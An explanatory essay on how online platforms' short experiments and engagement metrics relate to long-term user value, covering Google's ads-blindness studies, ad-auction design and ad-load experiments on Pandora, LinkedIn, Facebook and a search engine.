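# Short-term engagement and long-term user value: what platforms' own evidence shows

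## What platforms measure, and the argument from self-interest

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Google Search use experiments to choose many of their product changes. A team that wants to alter the ranking of a feed, the number of ads on a page or the timing of a notification gives the new version to a random sample of users, keeps another random sample on the old one, and compares what the two groups do over the next week or two. If the team's target metrics go up, the change usually goes out to everyone. This works as long as the first two weeks' results predict those of the following years, and sometimes they don't. Google, for instance, found that people who saw more ads gradually learned to ignore them. How often this happens is partly an empirical question. Whether a firm acting in its own financial interest will fix the problem on its own is a harder question,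 which platform executives, researchers and writers on AI risk have all tried to answer.

### Experiments, and what firms count in them

The experiment just described is an A/B test. Because chance decides who gets which version, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a daylong workshop with specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. The tests are short, usually lasting one to three weeks according to industry figures cited in the paper. They range from three days to three months because a social network sees its users daily, while a travel site may wait months for the next booking.

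A short test measures a change's short-run effect. The long-run effect is the difference the change makes once users have had months or years to alter their behaviour. The two effects can differ in size or have opposite signs, which is called a sign reversal. Everyone at the workshop agreed that platforms care most about outcomes they track by the quarter or the year, and that nobody could run ordinary tests long enough to observe them. Analysts therefore use a surrogate, a quantity they can measure in a short test and use to predict the long-run effect. The workshop's standard example was using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users over six months. The simplest surrogate is the short-run effect on the metric the firm cares about, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, but even that is not always available.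 For example, the number of people who use a product at least once a month has no obvious counterpart in a two-week test.

Some firms also withhold a batch of changes from a small group of users for months or years. Comparing this holdout group with everyone else shows the combined effect of the changes, but not how much each one contributed.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sorts platform metrics into types, following a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Engagement is an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention means that users keep coming back to the platform, and firms measure it by daily or monthly active users or by the number of sessions. High engagement does not always mean high retention. Someone can watch for three hours a night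 in the month before quitting, while someone else opens a weather app for ten seconds a day for a decade.

Platforms have a good reason to rank by predicted engagement, which is that it does seem to bring people back. Several firms at the workshop reported long experiments in which some users got a roughly chronological feed, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less. When Facebook and Instagram tried this in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively, on average over three months. (The comparison was with the full ranking formula, which has many other ingredients, so it does not isolate the contribution of the engagement predictions.)

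Firms try to measure satisfaction with surveys. An item-level survey asks about one specific item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, while a user-level survey asks about the platform as a whole. Platforms put item-level questions to only a small random sample of users, so the answers are sparse, but the sample includes people who rarely click on anything. Firms then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the predictions typically correlate with the real answers at about 0.2, which is weak, though higher correlations are possible in some cases. Ranking changes rarely move user-level satisfaction enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Firms also use quality metrics, which give an item the same score regardless of who is viewing it, such as the likelihood that it is spam or clickbait.

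User value is how much better off a product makes the person who uses it. No platform observes this directly. Clicks, return visits and survey answers are all evidence about it, and much of the argument over platforms is about which evidence to trust.

### Four meanings of "maximize"

Critics say that platforms maximize engagement, and executives deny it. Both can be right, because "maximizing engagement" can refer to several practices. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, based on the decision a metric is used in.

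| Level | What it decides | Time span | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | What the company or a team is aiming for | Quarters or years | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking items |
| Holdback objective | Whether a team has met its goal, judged against a holdout group | 6 to 12 months | Effect on items viewed, daily active users, quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a particular change | 1 to 2 weeks | Effect on clicks, items viewed, quality |
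| Weights in the ranking formula | Which items a user sees, and in what order | Each time the feed loads | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The bottom row needs a word of explanation. For each item that it might show, the platform computes a score, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × predicted quality + …

Each P is a model's estimate of the chance that the user will take a particular action on the item, and the firm sets each weight w. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms and adjustments. Firms want the weights that maximize long-run retention, but the workshop's participants knew of no agreed method for finding them. Experiments can test only a few combinations because each test needs many users and a long time. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but they make it hard to separate the effect of seeing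 an item from differences between the people who saw it and those who didn't.

The claim that a video app maximizes time spent might mean that the ranking formula gives weight to predicted watch time, or that teams release whatever raises minutes in a two-week test. It might also mean that a team's target for the half-year is a gap in minutes between its users and the holdout group, or that the chief executive has set a target for total minutes. Any of these can be true without the others. In *Ranking by Engagement*, the economist Tom Cunningham describes a common mixture in which individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while the leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a little more retention. Such a firm maximizes engagement in many of its launch decisions, even though that is not its overall goal.

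The ambiguity came up in court in February 2026, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in Los Angeles. A young woman had sued Meta and Google, claiming that they had designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and that she had been hooked as a child. Zuckerberg told the jury that he was "not trying to maximize the amount of time people spend every month" (Block and Sulkin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning*). The plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, in which average time on the app rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that milestones are what the company expects to see if it does good work, not goals (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026, *Takeaways*). In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he said that time spent had been one of Meta's major engagement goals until some point in 2017,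 and that the company had since focused on other metrics (WSOC-TV, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*).

All of this concerns top-level targets. A company can drop its target for total minutes and still release changes because they raise minutes in a test, or still give weight to predicted watch time in its formula. The exchange over milestones doesn't rule out either practice.

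### How a change can win the test and lose the user

Suppose people spend an average of 600 minutes a month on a video app, and 95% of each month's users return the next month. If a share r of users returns each month, the average user stays for 1/(1 − r) months. Here that is 1/0.05 = 20 months, so the average user spends 600 × 20 = 12,000 minutes on the app in total.

Now a team makes the next video play automatically. Viewing rises 5%, to 630 minutes a month, but some people come to dislike how they spend their evenings, and the monthly return rate falls from 95% to 94%. The expected lifetime drops to 1/0.06, or about 16.7 months. Lifetime viewing is then 630 × 16.7, or about 10,500 minutes, which is 12.5% less than before the change.

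In a two-week test, the team would mostly see the gain. About 2.5% of users leave the old version in that time and about 3% leave the new one, so even if the team counts every departed user as zero minutes, the group with the new version watches about 4.7% more. The departures are hard to detect, since a person who has been away for six days may have quit or may be on holiday. If the test continued, the new version's cumulative minutes would not fall behind until the twelfth month.

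The gain and the loss cancel out when 630/(1 − r) equals 12,000, which gives a return rate, r, of 94.75%. In general, a 5% rise in the rate at which people leave cancels out a 5% gain in minutes. Only one user in twenty leaves each month to begin with, so a 5% rise in that rate is a quarter of a percentage point. The calculation assumes that the return rate stays constant, that people who leave never come back, and that the firm values a minute next year as highly as a minute today. A firm that discounts the future would accept a somewhat larger loss of users.

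In this case, minutes per month illustrate Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop tracking what it stood for when people push hard to raise it. The harder a team selects for the measure, the more it will pick changes that raise it without improving what it stood for.

### The self-interest argument

Someone who accepts Goodhart's law can still argue that platforms can handle this problem themselves, because firms abandon bad measures that lose them money. The invented app is losing an eighth of its viewing, so its owner has good reason to find out why and to judge the next change by something better than two weeks of minutes watched. YouTube did something like this in 2012, when it moved from clicks towards watch time. On this view, commercial pressure keeps correcting a platform's measures as they drift away from user value.

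Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Gains that harm users show up later as lost use or lost revenue.
2. The firm can detect that loss and connect it with the change that caused it.
3. Correcting it pays.
4. The signals that the firm counts as loss also register damage to what users want.

Executives mostly assert the first and the third. In the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that more attention is always good for Meta's business, and asked why people who felt they were having a bad experience would "keep using the product". He added that people who do not feel safe in a community eventually join another (*Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, Michigan Public, 2026). A week earlier, Instagram head Adam Mosseri had told the same jury that protecting minors over the long run is "good for the business and for profit" (*Instagram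 CEO denies addiction claims in landmark US trial*, The Star, 2026). He also said that decisions that earn money at the expense of people's well-being are not good for the company over the long run (Newsday, 2026).

In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, then in charge of Facebook's global affairs, responded to the charge that social media companies exploit human weaknesses in a relentless pursuit of profit. In his version of the argument from self-interest, the loss comes from advertisers. He argued, in a passage that The Independent quoted, that advertisers do not want their brands next to hateful content and that a boycott had shown that Facebook's "financial self-interest is to reduce it". This widens the first premise, since a firm can lose revenue over a harm that drives no user away. It also makes the correction of a harm depend on whether advertisers object to it.

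Researchers with experience inside platforms make a more qualified case and describe a mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms put substantial weight on quality metrics in ranking and so give up some engagement, at least in the short run. Participants in their workshop generally believed that many such metrics raise long-run retention significantly. This account matches the first three premises: low-quality items drive users away, the firm's staff notice, and demoting the items benefits the firm. But the same researchers see "much unrealized potential" in such signals, so they are not claiming that firms have already made every correction that would benefit them.

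The third premise holds only if the loss outweighs the gain. If the return rate in the invented app had fallen only to 94.8%, lifetime minutes would have risen by about 1%. Some users would still have left because of the change, but a firm that counted minutes would have been right, by that measure, to keep it.

People who worry about advanced AI have also debated this argument. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in "What Failure Looks Like" that organizations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete those with goals that are hard to measure, and that AI could make this much worse. In the discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a critic objected that this holds only where success depends on people who watch the metrics rather than on reality. "An organisation which optimises for short-term customer retention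 loses long-term customer retention", the critic wrote, and a firm that chases revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that chases sustainable growth. Christiano answered that making money, adding users and surviving over the long term are easily measured goals too, and that firms do well at them because these goals are so close to their short-run proxies.

His answer shows why the fourth premise needs its own support. A firm that switches from measuring minutes of use over two weeks to measuring retention over two years has a better measure, but it may still differ from what users want. Suppose someone joins a network for news of old friends and, after a year of its recommendations, mainly wants to watch strangers quarrel. This person comes back every day, watches for longer and says in surveys that the quarrels were worth the time. If the change has harmed them, it hasn't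 made them leave, so the firm has no loss to trace or correct. Christiano made a similar point about AI systems in the same discussion, saying that if training on short tasks carries over to long ones, it is still "completely unclear" that training on what people can measure carries over to what they cannot.

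## How Google measured the way users learn to ignore ads

Advertisers pay Google when someone clicks on their search ads, so Google can usually raise its revenue for a week or two by showing more ads. The extra ads tend to be worse, because the most promising ones have already won space in the auction. People who keep seeing poor ads may start to skip all ads, including the good ones. Ads blindness is this learned drop in how likely people are to look at or click ads. Ads sightedness is the opposite, a learned rise after seeing a run of good ads.

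*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured both and learned to predict them from short tests. All three researchers worked on search ads at Google, and they summarized the work for other data scientists in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Their studies helped persuade Google to change its ad auction in 2011 and later to remove about half of the ads from its search results on phones.

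### Why a longer test is not enough

If two weeks is too short for users to learn anything, the natural remedy is to run the same A/B test for six months. Suppose Google gives one group of users an extra ad per page for that long. On any given day, the difference between this group and the others is a sum:

observed difference = direct effect + learned effect

The direct effect is the extra revenue from giving someone with no previous experience of the added ad one more thing to click. The learned effect comes from how months of extra ads have changed the user's habits. The experiment measures only the sum of the two, and a change in that sum doesn't necessarily come from learning, because the direct effect also changes over time. Shops may bid more for ads before Christmas than in February, and other teams at Google keep updating the system that serves the ads. If the revenue gain falls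 from 10% to 8% over the six months, users may have learned to ignore ads, or an extra ad may be worth less than it was in the autumn.

Learned effects are often much smaller than direct ones, so a modest drift in the direct effect can hide them completely. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for the drift with statistical modelling, because too many things could cause it and the researchers could rarely predict which would interact with the change under test. Even a successful model would have been hard to use, because its conclusion would have depended on its assumptions, and nobody wants to base an expensive decision about ads on those.

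### Comparing people who see the same ads

Google solved this problem by comparing users who were seeing the same version of the product but had seen different versions before. The direct effect was then the same for everyone, so any remaining difference must have come from past experience. Google used two experimental designs to make this comparison.

The simpler one adds a post-period to an ordinary A/B test:

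1. In a pre-period, both groups get the old version. If they already behave differently, something is wrong with the way the experiment divided them.
2. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group gets the new version and the other keeps the old one.
3. In the post-period, both groups get the old version again. If the people who had the extra ads now click less than the others on identical pages, the gap is the learned effect.

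The drawback is that a team gets the result only after the treatment has ended, so it may wait months without any sign of what is happening.

The other design, the cookie-cookie-day comparison, produces a measurement every day. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser, and Google's experiments use cookies to assign people to groups. One group of cookies gets the new version every day of the study. Each day, Google also gives the new version to a fresh random sample from a large pool of cookies that otherwise get the old version. On day 60, for example, both groups see the new version, but the first has had it for two months while the second has almost always had the old one.

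An example with invented numbers shows how this separates the two effects. Suppose the new version has more ads per page, and the click rates on day 60 are as follows.

| Group | Version today | Version before today | Clicks per 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Old | Old | 3.30 |
| Sample drawn today | New | Old | 3.00 |
| Fixed group | New | New | 2.91 |

The fall from 3.30 to 3.00, about 9%, is the direct effect on clicks per ad, since the page now includes weaker ads. The further 3% fall, from 3.00 to 2.91, is ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test would compare 3.30 with 2.91 and show a fall of about 12%, with no way to separate the two effects.

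The method can be used for more than ads. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a later paper on estimating long-run effects, explains it with two time periods and three groups. One group keeps the old version throughout, another has the new version throughout, and the third switches from old to new halfway. In the second period, the group that switched sees the same product as the group that had the new version from the start, so a statistically significant difference in how they behave reflects learning.

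Cookies don't track people perfectly. Someone who clears their cookies or switches devices looks like a new user and may land in a different group, while keeping the habits they learned in the old one. This mixing should make the groups more alike and the learned effect look smaller than it is. Cookies that survive for months may also belong to atypical users.

Hohnhold and colleagues say people often ask them whether this kind of bias could explain the whole effect. They reply that ad quality predicts the measured changes in behaviour, and that there is no obvious reason why it should predict a fault in the cookies. They also ran negative controls, which are tests where no effect should appear, and checked that effects varied sensibly with the size of the change. This is a good reply to the suggestion that ads blindness is an artefact, but it does not establish how much the mixing of groups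 shrinks the estimates.

### How quickly people learn

The daily comparison let the team watch learning as it happened. They followed ten changes to the ads system, which varied the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In some groups people became more willing to click and in others less, depending on the average quality of the ads they saw. Each group moved quickly at first and then levelled off. An exponential curve described the process reasonably well:

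L(t) = L × (1 − e^(−t/T))

Here L(t) is the learned change in clicking after t days, L is the change that users eventually reach, and T sets the speed. Users have reached about 63% of L after T days and about 95% after 3T days. The ten changes had different values of L, but the same T fitted them all. A team that knows T can therefore estimate the final effect before users have finished learning. The curves describe whole groups, so they don't show whether each person changes gradually or some people abruptly give up on ads.

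In an invented example, a heavier ad load raises revenue by 10% among users who haven't yet learned to ignore ads. Revenue is proportional to clicks, and nothing else changes. The gain disappears when 1.10 × (1 + L) = 1, which means a fall in clicking of about 9% (L = −9.1%). If L is −12%, revenue ends up 3.2% lower than it was before the change. The table shows both cases, with T set at 60 days.

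| Day | Share of learning complete | Revenue change if L = −9.1% | Revenue change if L = −12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | +7.9% | +7.3% |
| 60 | 63% | +3.7% | +1.7% |
| 90 | 78% | +2.2% | −0.3% |
| 180 | 95% | +0.5% | −2.5% |
| Eventually | 100% | 0% | −3.2% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of 8.9% in one case and 8.6% in the other. An ordinary test could easily fail to tell these apart, although one change doesn't hurt revenue and the other eventually reduces it for as long as the change stays in place. In the losing case, daily revenue drops below its old level on about day 85. The early gains offset the losses until about eight months in, so a manager with quarterly targets could make the change, report a good first quarter and move on.

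### Predicting the learning from a short test

Google couldn't run a study of several months for every change to its ads, so it needed a faster measure to use instead. According to the paper's abstract, the quality of the ads people have previously seen or clicked drives the learning. The researchers measured quality by ad relevance, which is how well the ad fits the search, and by the quality of the landing page, which opens after the click. A team can measure both within days.

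The simplest model of this kind would be a weighted sum:

predicted L = a × change in ad relevance + b × change in landing-page quality

The long-term studies supply the weights a and b. If a new version raised revenue by 10% in a short test but lowered quality enough for the model to predict a 12% fall in clicking, the team could forecast a 3.2% loss of revenue without waiting for it. Google used its predictions in roughly this way to build a long-run criterion for judging experiments.

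Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data, because each data point for their model was a complete long-term study, usually with about three months of treatment. With so few data points, a model with many inputs can fit past results perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Several of the studies had also tested similar changes, which made models harder to check. The usual check is to leave out one study and see whether a model built on the rest predicts it, but this is too easy to pass if the rest include a near copy of that study. The team preferred simple models that a person could interpret, partly for this reason.

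The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but not for changes to the interface, which the researchers found much harder to model. If Google made its ads look more like ordinary search results, for example, people might click more at first and grow warier later. But the relevance of the ads and the quality of their landing pages would not change, so a model based only on those two factors would predict no learning.

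### The auction and the phones

Google sells space on its results page by auction, and a ranking function decides which ads appear and in what order. In 2011 Google changed this function to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, with more emphasis on whether users were satisfied after they clicked. An ad could now lose its place if it made people less willing to click on other ads later. Long-term studies helped motivate and evaluate the change.

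This may be the change Google announced to advertisers that October, when it said it was giving more weight to relevance and landing-page quality, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Quality Score Boosts Landing Page Factor* (2011) reported. The dates and the description match, but the report doesn't mention the studies. Before this, Google had used short-run measures of user satisfaction as a proxy for the long-run effect, according to a passage by the Google researchers quoted in Gwern's analysis of the costs of advertising, *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (2017).

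The other decision was to cut the ad load in mobile search results, because the team saw strong learned effects on phones. Google cut it by about 50% over two years, in a series of launches. It released one launch to another tenth of traffic each week for ten weeks, and compared each tenth with a holdout group. Clicks per ad rose at once because the remaining ads were better, then kept rising as people learned that the ads were worth looking at. The staggered release worked much like the cookie-cookie-day comparison, since Google could compare people who already had the lighter load with those who had just received it.

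The effect of this cut on revenue is easy to overstate. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, gives the popular version, in which Google "makes more money in the long-term" by showing fewer ads. But the introduction to the paper by Hohnhold and colleagues describes the cut as substantially negative for revenue in the short term and neutral in the long term. Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage that Gwern quotes, the researchers say they "estimated" that users would respond so well that the long-run change in revenue would be a net positive. The abstract describes the long-term effect as "neutral, or even positive".

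The safest reading is that Google expected to halve the ads on phones with only a temporary loss of revenue. A sign reversal would require the lighter ad load to earn more in the end. The claim that it did so rests on the researchers' own estimate, and they didn't publish the size of the gain.

The blog post also lists lost retention among the costs of too many ads. For Google search, the researchers didn't find that. They broke revenue down into a product:

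revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

Google's researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or the number of tasks per user in their search ad experiments. A task is something the user is trying to get done, which may take several searches. The researchers suspected that Google's attention to quality had kept its ads from becoming bad enough to drive people away, and noted that experiments on other sites suggested learning could reduce overall use.

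The loss Google measured came from users who stayed but clicked on fewer ads, whereas the self-interest argument usually assumes that harmed users leave. A team that judged ad load only by whether users came back would probably have seen no reason to cut it. Google could see the damage because its revenue depended directly on ad clicks.

Gwern used the same equation to question the revenue result. If Google halves the number of ads per search, the other terms must together double for revenue to stay level. The published graph shows clicks per ad rising by at most about 20%. With a rise of 18%, revenue would be 0.5 × 1.18 = 0.59 of its old level, so the remaining terms would together have to grow by 69%. Gwern assumed the price per click had not changed and concluded that people must have been searching far more often, which would mean the old ad load had been suppressing a large number of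 searches.

The calculation combines two figures that don't belong together, because the graph covers a single launch while the 50% cut is the total for the whole series. The price per click may also have risen. If Google dropped the ads that earned least, the average price of the rest would be higher automatically, and advertisers competing for fewer spaces might also bid more. Experiments that divide up users can't capture any such increase in bids, because the same advertisers bid in both groups, a limitation that Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge. Still, Gwern is right that the paper doesn't say how much each term contributed, so people outside Google can't check the result. Gwern wrote to the researchers several times for details but got no reply.

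After reducing the number of ads on phones, Google began in mid-2015 to allow a third text ad above the ordinary results, and a year later a fourth on some searches, according to MarTech's *The biggest Google ad updates are also the quietest*. The third ad raised the maximum by half, and MarTech says it significantly increased what advertisers spent. Google announced neither change at the time and published no long-term study comparable to the one that had justified the cut, though it may have had good evidence that users would tolerate the additional ads. The higher maximum also doesn't mean that the average page went back to its old ad load.

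### An auction designed for users who learn

The 2011 change adjusted an existing ranking function. In *User Response in Ad Auctions*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023) worked out the best auction for a platform that designs it around user learning from the start. Most of them were at Google Research, and they cite the earlier experiments as their motivation.

In their model, a user has a propensity to click, c, between 0 and 1. Each ad the user sees can change c before the next round, so a bad ad lowers the expected revenue from every ad that follows it. The platform tries to maximize its total revenue over all rounds, multiplying revenue by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for each round of delay. This is a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice brings a reward now and also changes the situation for the next choice.

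When there is one space to fill, the best auction gives each ad a score:

score = c × φ + γ × (expected future revenue if the ad appears − expected future revenue if the space stays empty)

The platform shows the ad with the highest score, or no ad if no score is positive. φ is the advertiser's "virtual value", a standard quantity in auction theory. It equals what the ad is worth to the advertiser minus an allowance for the platform not knowing this figure and so being unable to charge all of it. If the platform knows only that the worth v lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then φ = 2v − 1. An auction that ignored learning would rank ads by φ alone. The rest of the formula corrects for the ad's effect on the user.

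Suppose c is 0.5 and two ads compete. A misleading ad is worth 0.9 to its advertiser, so φ is 0.8 and its immediate contribution is 0.40. A useful ad is worth 0.7, so φ is 0.4 and its contribution is 0.20. The misleading ad wins if only immediate revenue counts. But if it reduces discounted future revenue by 0.25 and the useful ad increases it by 0.05, the scores become 0.15 and 0.25, and the useful ad wins. If the misleading ad were the only bidder and reduced future revenue by 0.45, its score would be −0.05, and the platform would do better to leave the space empty. The correction can also make it worthwhile to show an ad with a slightly negative φ, which an ordinary revenue-maximizing auction would reject, if seeing the ad makes the user more willing to click in future.

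Cai and colleagues also show that a much simpler auction can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible long-run revenue. The platform sets a minimum price for each advertiser and removes any bid below it. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the larger of its own minimum and the second-highest bid. By adjusting the minimums, the platform controls which ads users see and so what they learn.

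These theorems hold for a model in which advertisers treat every auction separately. The researchers argue that this assumption is reasonable because an advertiser doesn't know who the user is and may never meet the same one twice. This is also why the platform has to make the correction itself. An advertiser with a misleading ad keeps the sale, while later advertisers and Google lose money because of the user's distrust. Since Google collects revenue from the whole sequence, it has a financial reason to protect users from ads that put them off clicking. For this kind of harm, the argument that self-interest leads platforms to protect users rests on a sound mechanism and is supported by at least one large correction.

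The protection covers only harms that reduce c. A loan ad could leave a borrower much worse off without making them less likely to click next time, and in the model that ad would cost the platform nothing. Google's experiments have the same limitation, because they measured whether people remained willing to click on ads, not whether the ads did them any good.

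## Ad-load experiments on Pandora, LinkedIn, Facebook and a search engine

Google's findings come from search ads, which appear while people are already looking for something and are easy to skip. Ads that interrupt a song or a feed of friends' posts are harder to ignore, so too many might drive people away, an effect Google did not observe. Experiments on Pandora and Facebook found that ads reduce use, but the losses were small, and a firm that cared only about its own revenue might reasonably accept them.

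### How much listening an extra ad costs

Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied the number of audio ads its listeners heard. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million people. There were three, four or six ad breaks an hour, and each break had one ad, two ads, or alternately one and two. Pandora gave each of the nine combinations to 1% of its listeners for 21 months. It kept a control group of 10% on its usual schedule of four breaks an hour, with an average of 1.5 ads in each.

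The ad loads differed less than planned. The heaviest schedule allowed 12 ads an hour and the lightest allowed 3, but listeners heard averages of 5.0 and 2.7. Pandora often had no suitable ad to play, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile apps.

By the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced total listening by about 2.1%, and the relationship was nearly linear across the range that Pandora tested. The elasticity of listening hours (the percentage change in hours when the number of ads rises by 1%) was about −0.02 early in the experiment and −0.07 at the end, and the effect settled only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three.

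Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or not at all. Goli and colleagues attribute about 40% of the missing hours to people who never opened Pandora in the final month, 42% to fewer days of listening among the rest, and 18% to shorter listening on the days when people did use it. The self-interest argument assumes this kind of loss, in which users who have a worse experience come back less.

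For each extra ad per hour, the share of people with an ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month, was 0.14 percentage points higher at the end of the experiment, and the share who had stopped listening was 0.34 points higher. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond by subscribing, while the younger group was more likely to leave. Pandora earns money when someone subscribes to escape the ads, so its accounts would show part of the harm as a gain.

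Pandora could not have learned most of this from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of ads using only the 18 million listeners in the control group. A simple comparison of people who happened to hear more or fewer ads suggested that each extra ad per hour cut listening by 3.5%, compared with 2.1% in the experiment. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening raised the estimate to 6.3%. A more elaborate method, based on lasting differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups, gave 11.5%.

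One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour. In the records, this looks as if hearing fewer ads caused people to listen more. The same records also gave the false impression that more ads would reduce subscriptions.

These mistakes would have benefited listeners, since a manager who overestimates the loss will choose fewer ads. They still count against the second premise of the self-interest argument, that a firm can detect a loss and trace it to its cause. Before the experiment, Pandora had almost no data on how sensitive its listeners were to ads.

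### Why more ads can still pay

Understating the loss by a factor of three might not change the decision. If Pandora played 10% more ads at the same price per ad, the short-run elasticity implies that listening would fall by 0.2% and ad revenue would rise by 9.8%. The long-run elasticity implies a 0.7% fall in listening and a 9.2% rise in revenue. At a constant price, a small increase in ads stops raising revenue only when 1% more ads reduces listening by 1%, which would require Pandora's listeners to be about 14 times as sensitive as the long-run elasticity implies.

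It is unclear whether Pandora would have gained, because its agreement with the researchers barred them from publishing a cost-benefit analysis. They did warn that playing more ads to everyone to sell subscriptions might be too costly, given how many listeners would leave.

In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three to nine, with six as the usual setting. About a million members had each setting for roughly three months. The researchers separated immediate from learned effects with Google's cookie-cookie-day method, using member accounts in place of cookies. More ads raised revenue but reduced both clicks per ad and interactions with the feed. Members who saw more ads also learned to click less, which reduced the revenue gain, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate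 one.

Three months may have been too short to see the full effect. Most of the learned effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them, and Pandora's took more than a year to settle. LinkedIn's daily visitors adjusted quickly, while people who seldom visited took longer. Total interactions with the feed dropped immediately and then stayed flat, but the number of people who interacted with it kept changing, so a team that tracked only the total could have missed a slow loss of occasional users.

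Facebook has the longest-running experiment of this kind. Since 2013 it has kept a holdout group, about 0.5% of its users in 2022, who see almost no ads. Facebook assigns people to the group at random when they join, so members have never had ads in their main feed. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to study whether ads make users worse off. In the 2024 version, they reported that surveyed users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those without.

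In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment and estimated the elasticity of time spent at about −0.09 on Facebook and −0.04 on Instagram. Even removing every ad would therefore increase use only modestly on both platforms.

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that did not need Facebook's cooperation. The 1,810 American participants installed a browser extension on their computers, which hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Over six weeks, that group's time on Facebook rose by about 6%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. This implies an elasticity of −0.07, while an alternative analysis that gave less weight to extreme users put it at −0.16. The effects changed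 little over 19 weeks, though Pandora's experiment ran much longer.

The extension also swapped some people's targeted ads for ones that Facebook had chosen for other users. The number of ads stayed the same, but the ads were less relevant. After six weeks there was no clear effect on time spent, but over the full 19 weeks these users spent 13% less time on Facebook than their control group. This suggests that the relevance of ads can matter more than their number, as Google also found in its experiments, and that a test of ordinary length can miss the damage from worse ads.

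### What ads cost the people who see them

A small fall in use can accompany a large harm to users. Someone may dislike the ads on Facebook and stay because their friends are there. To measure user value more directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each of 53,083 users in 13 countries a single amount, between $5 and $100, to give up Facebook for a month. They told users that some of those who accepted would actually be paid, then estimated the amount that half of the users would refuse.

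That sum was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected a gap of more than $3.18, or about 10% of the total. Either the ads caused the typical user less than $3.18 worth of annoyance, or their benefits, such as helping people find useful products, made up for most of it.

The survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it could have missed anyone whom the ads had driven away. Among those who saw the invitation, 3.1% of people without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of people with ads. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study. In their smaller experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who were at universities, also found no significant change in how much money people would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks,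 but their estimate was much less precise.

Goodman and colleagues used a different method and found a larger cost. They paid people $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, which showed how strongly use responds to money. By comparing this with the response to ads, they estimated that seeing ads was like paying a tax of $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 a day on Instagram. After that cost, they estimated that the average user still gained about $3.40 a day from Facebook and $2.10 a day from Instagram.

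Over 30 days, $0.70 a day comes to $21, far more than the gap that the survey could have detected. This is partly because Goodman and colleagues also put a much higher value on Facebook itself. Their cost of ads is 17% of that value, compared with a likely maximum of about 10% in the survey. Their figures also describe average users in the United States, while the survey describes the median user across 13 countries. These differences do not fully explain the disagreement. The researchers had worked for Meta in the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it, although Meta did not fund the paper.

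Some ads make a service more useful. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied a two-month experiment on 3.3 million American users of an unnamed search engine. One group saw the usual results page. For the other, the search engine raised the quality score an ad needed to appear in the main column, which moved about 17% of the ads there to the side of the page.

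The people with more prominent ads made 2.47% more searches, and the search engine earned 4.3% to 14.6% more revenue. These users also started more separate sessions, which suggests they weren't just searching again because they hadn't found what they wanted. The difference in use persisted after the experiment ended. People who had previously looked for a rival search engine, and could presumably switch easily, increased their use by more than the average.

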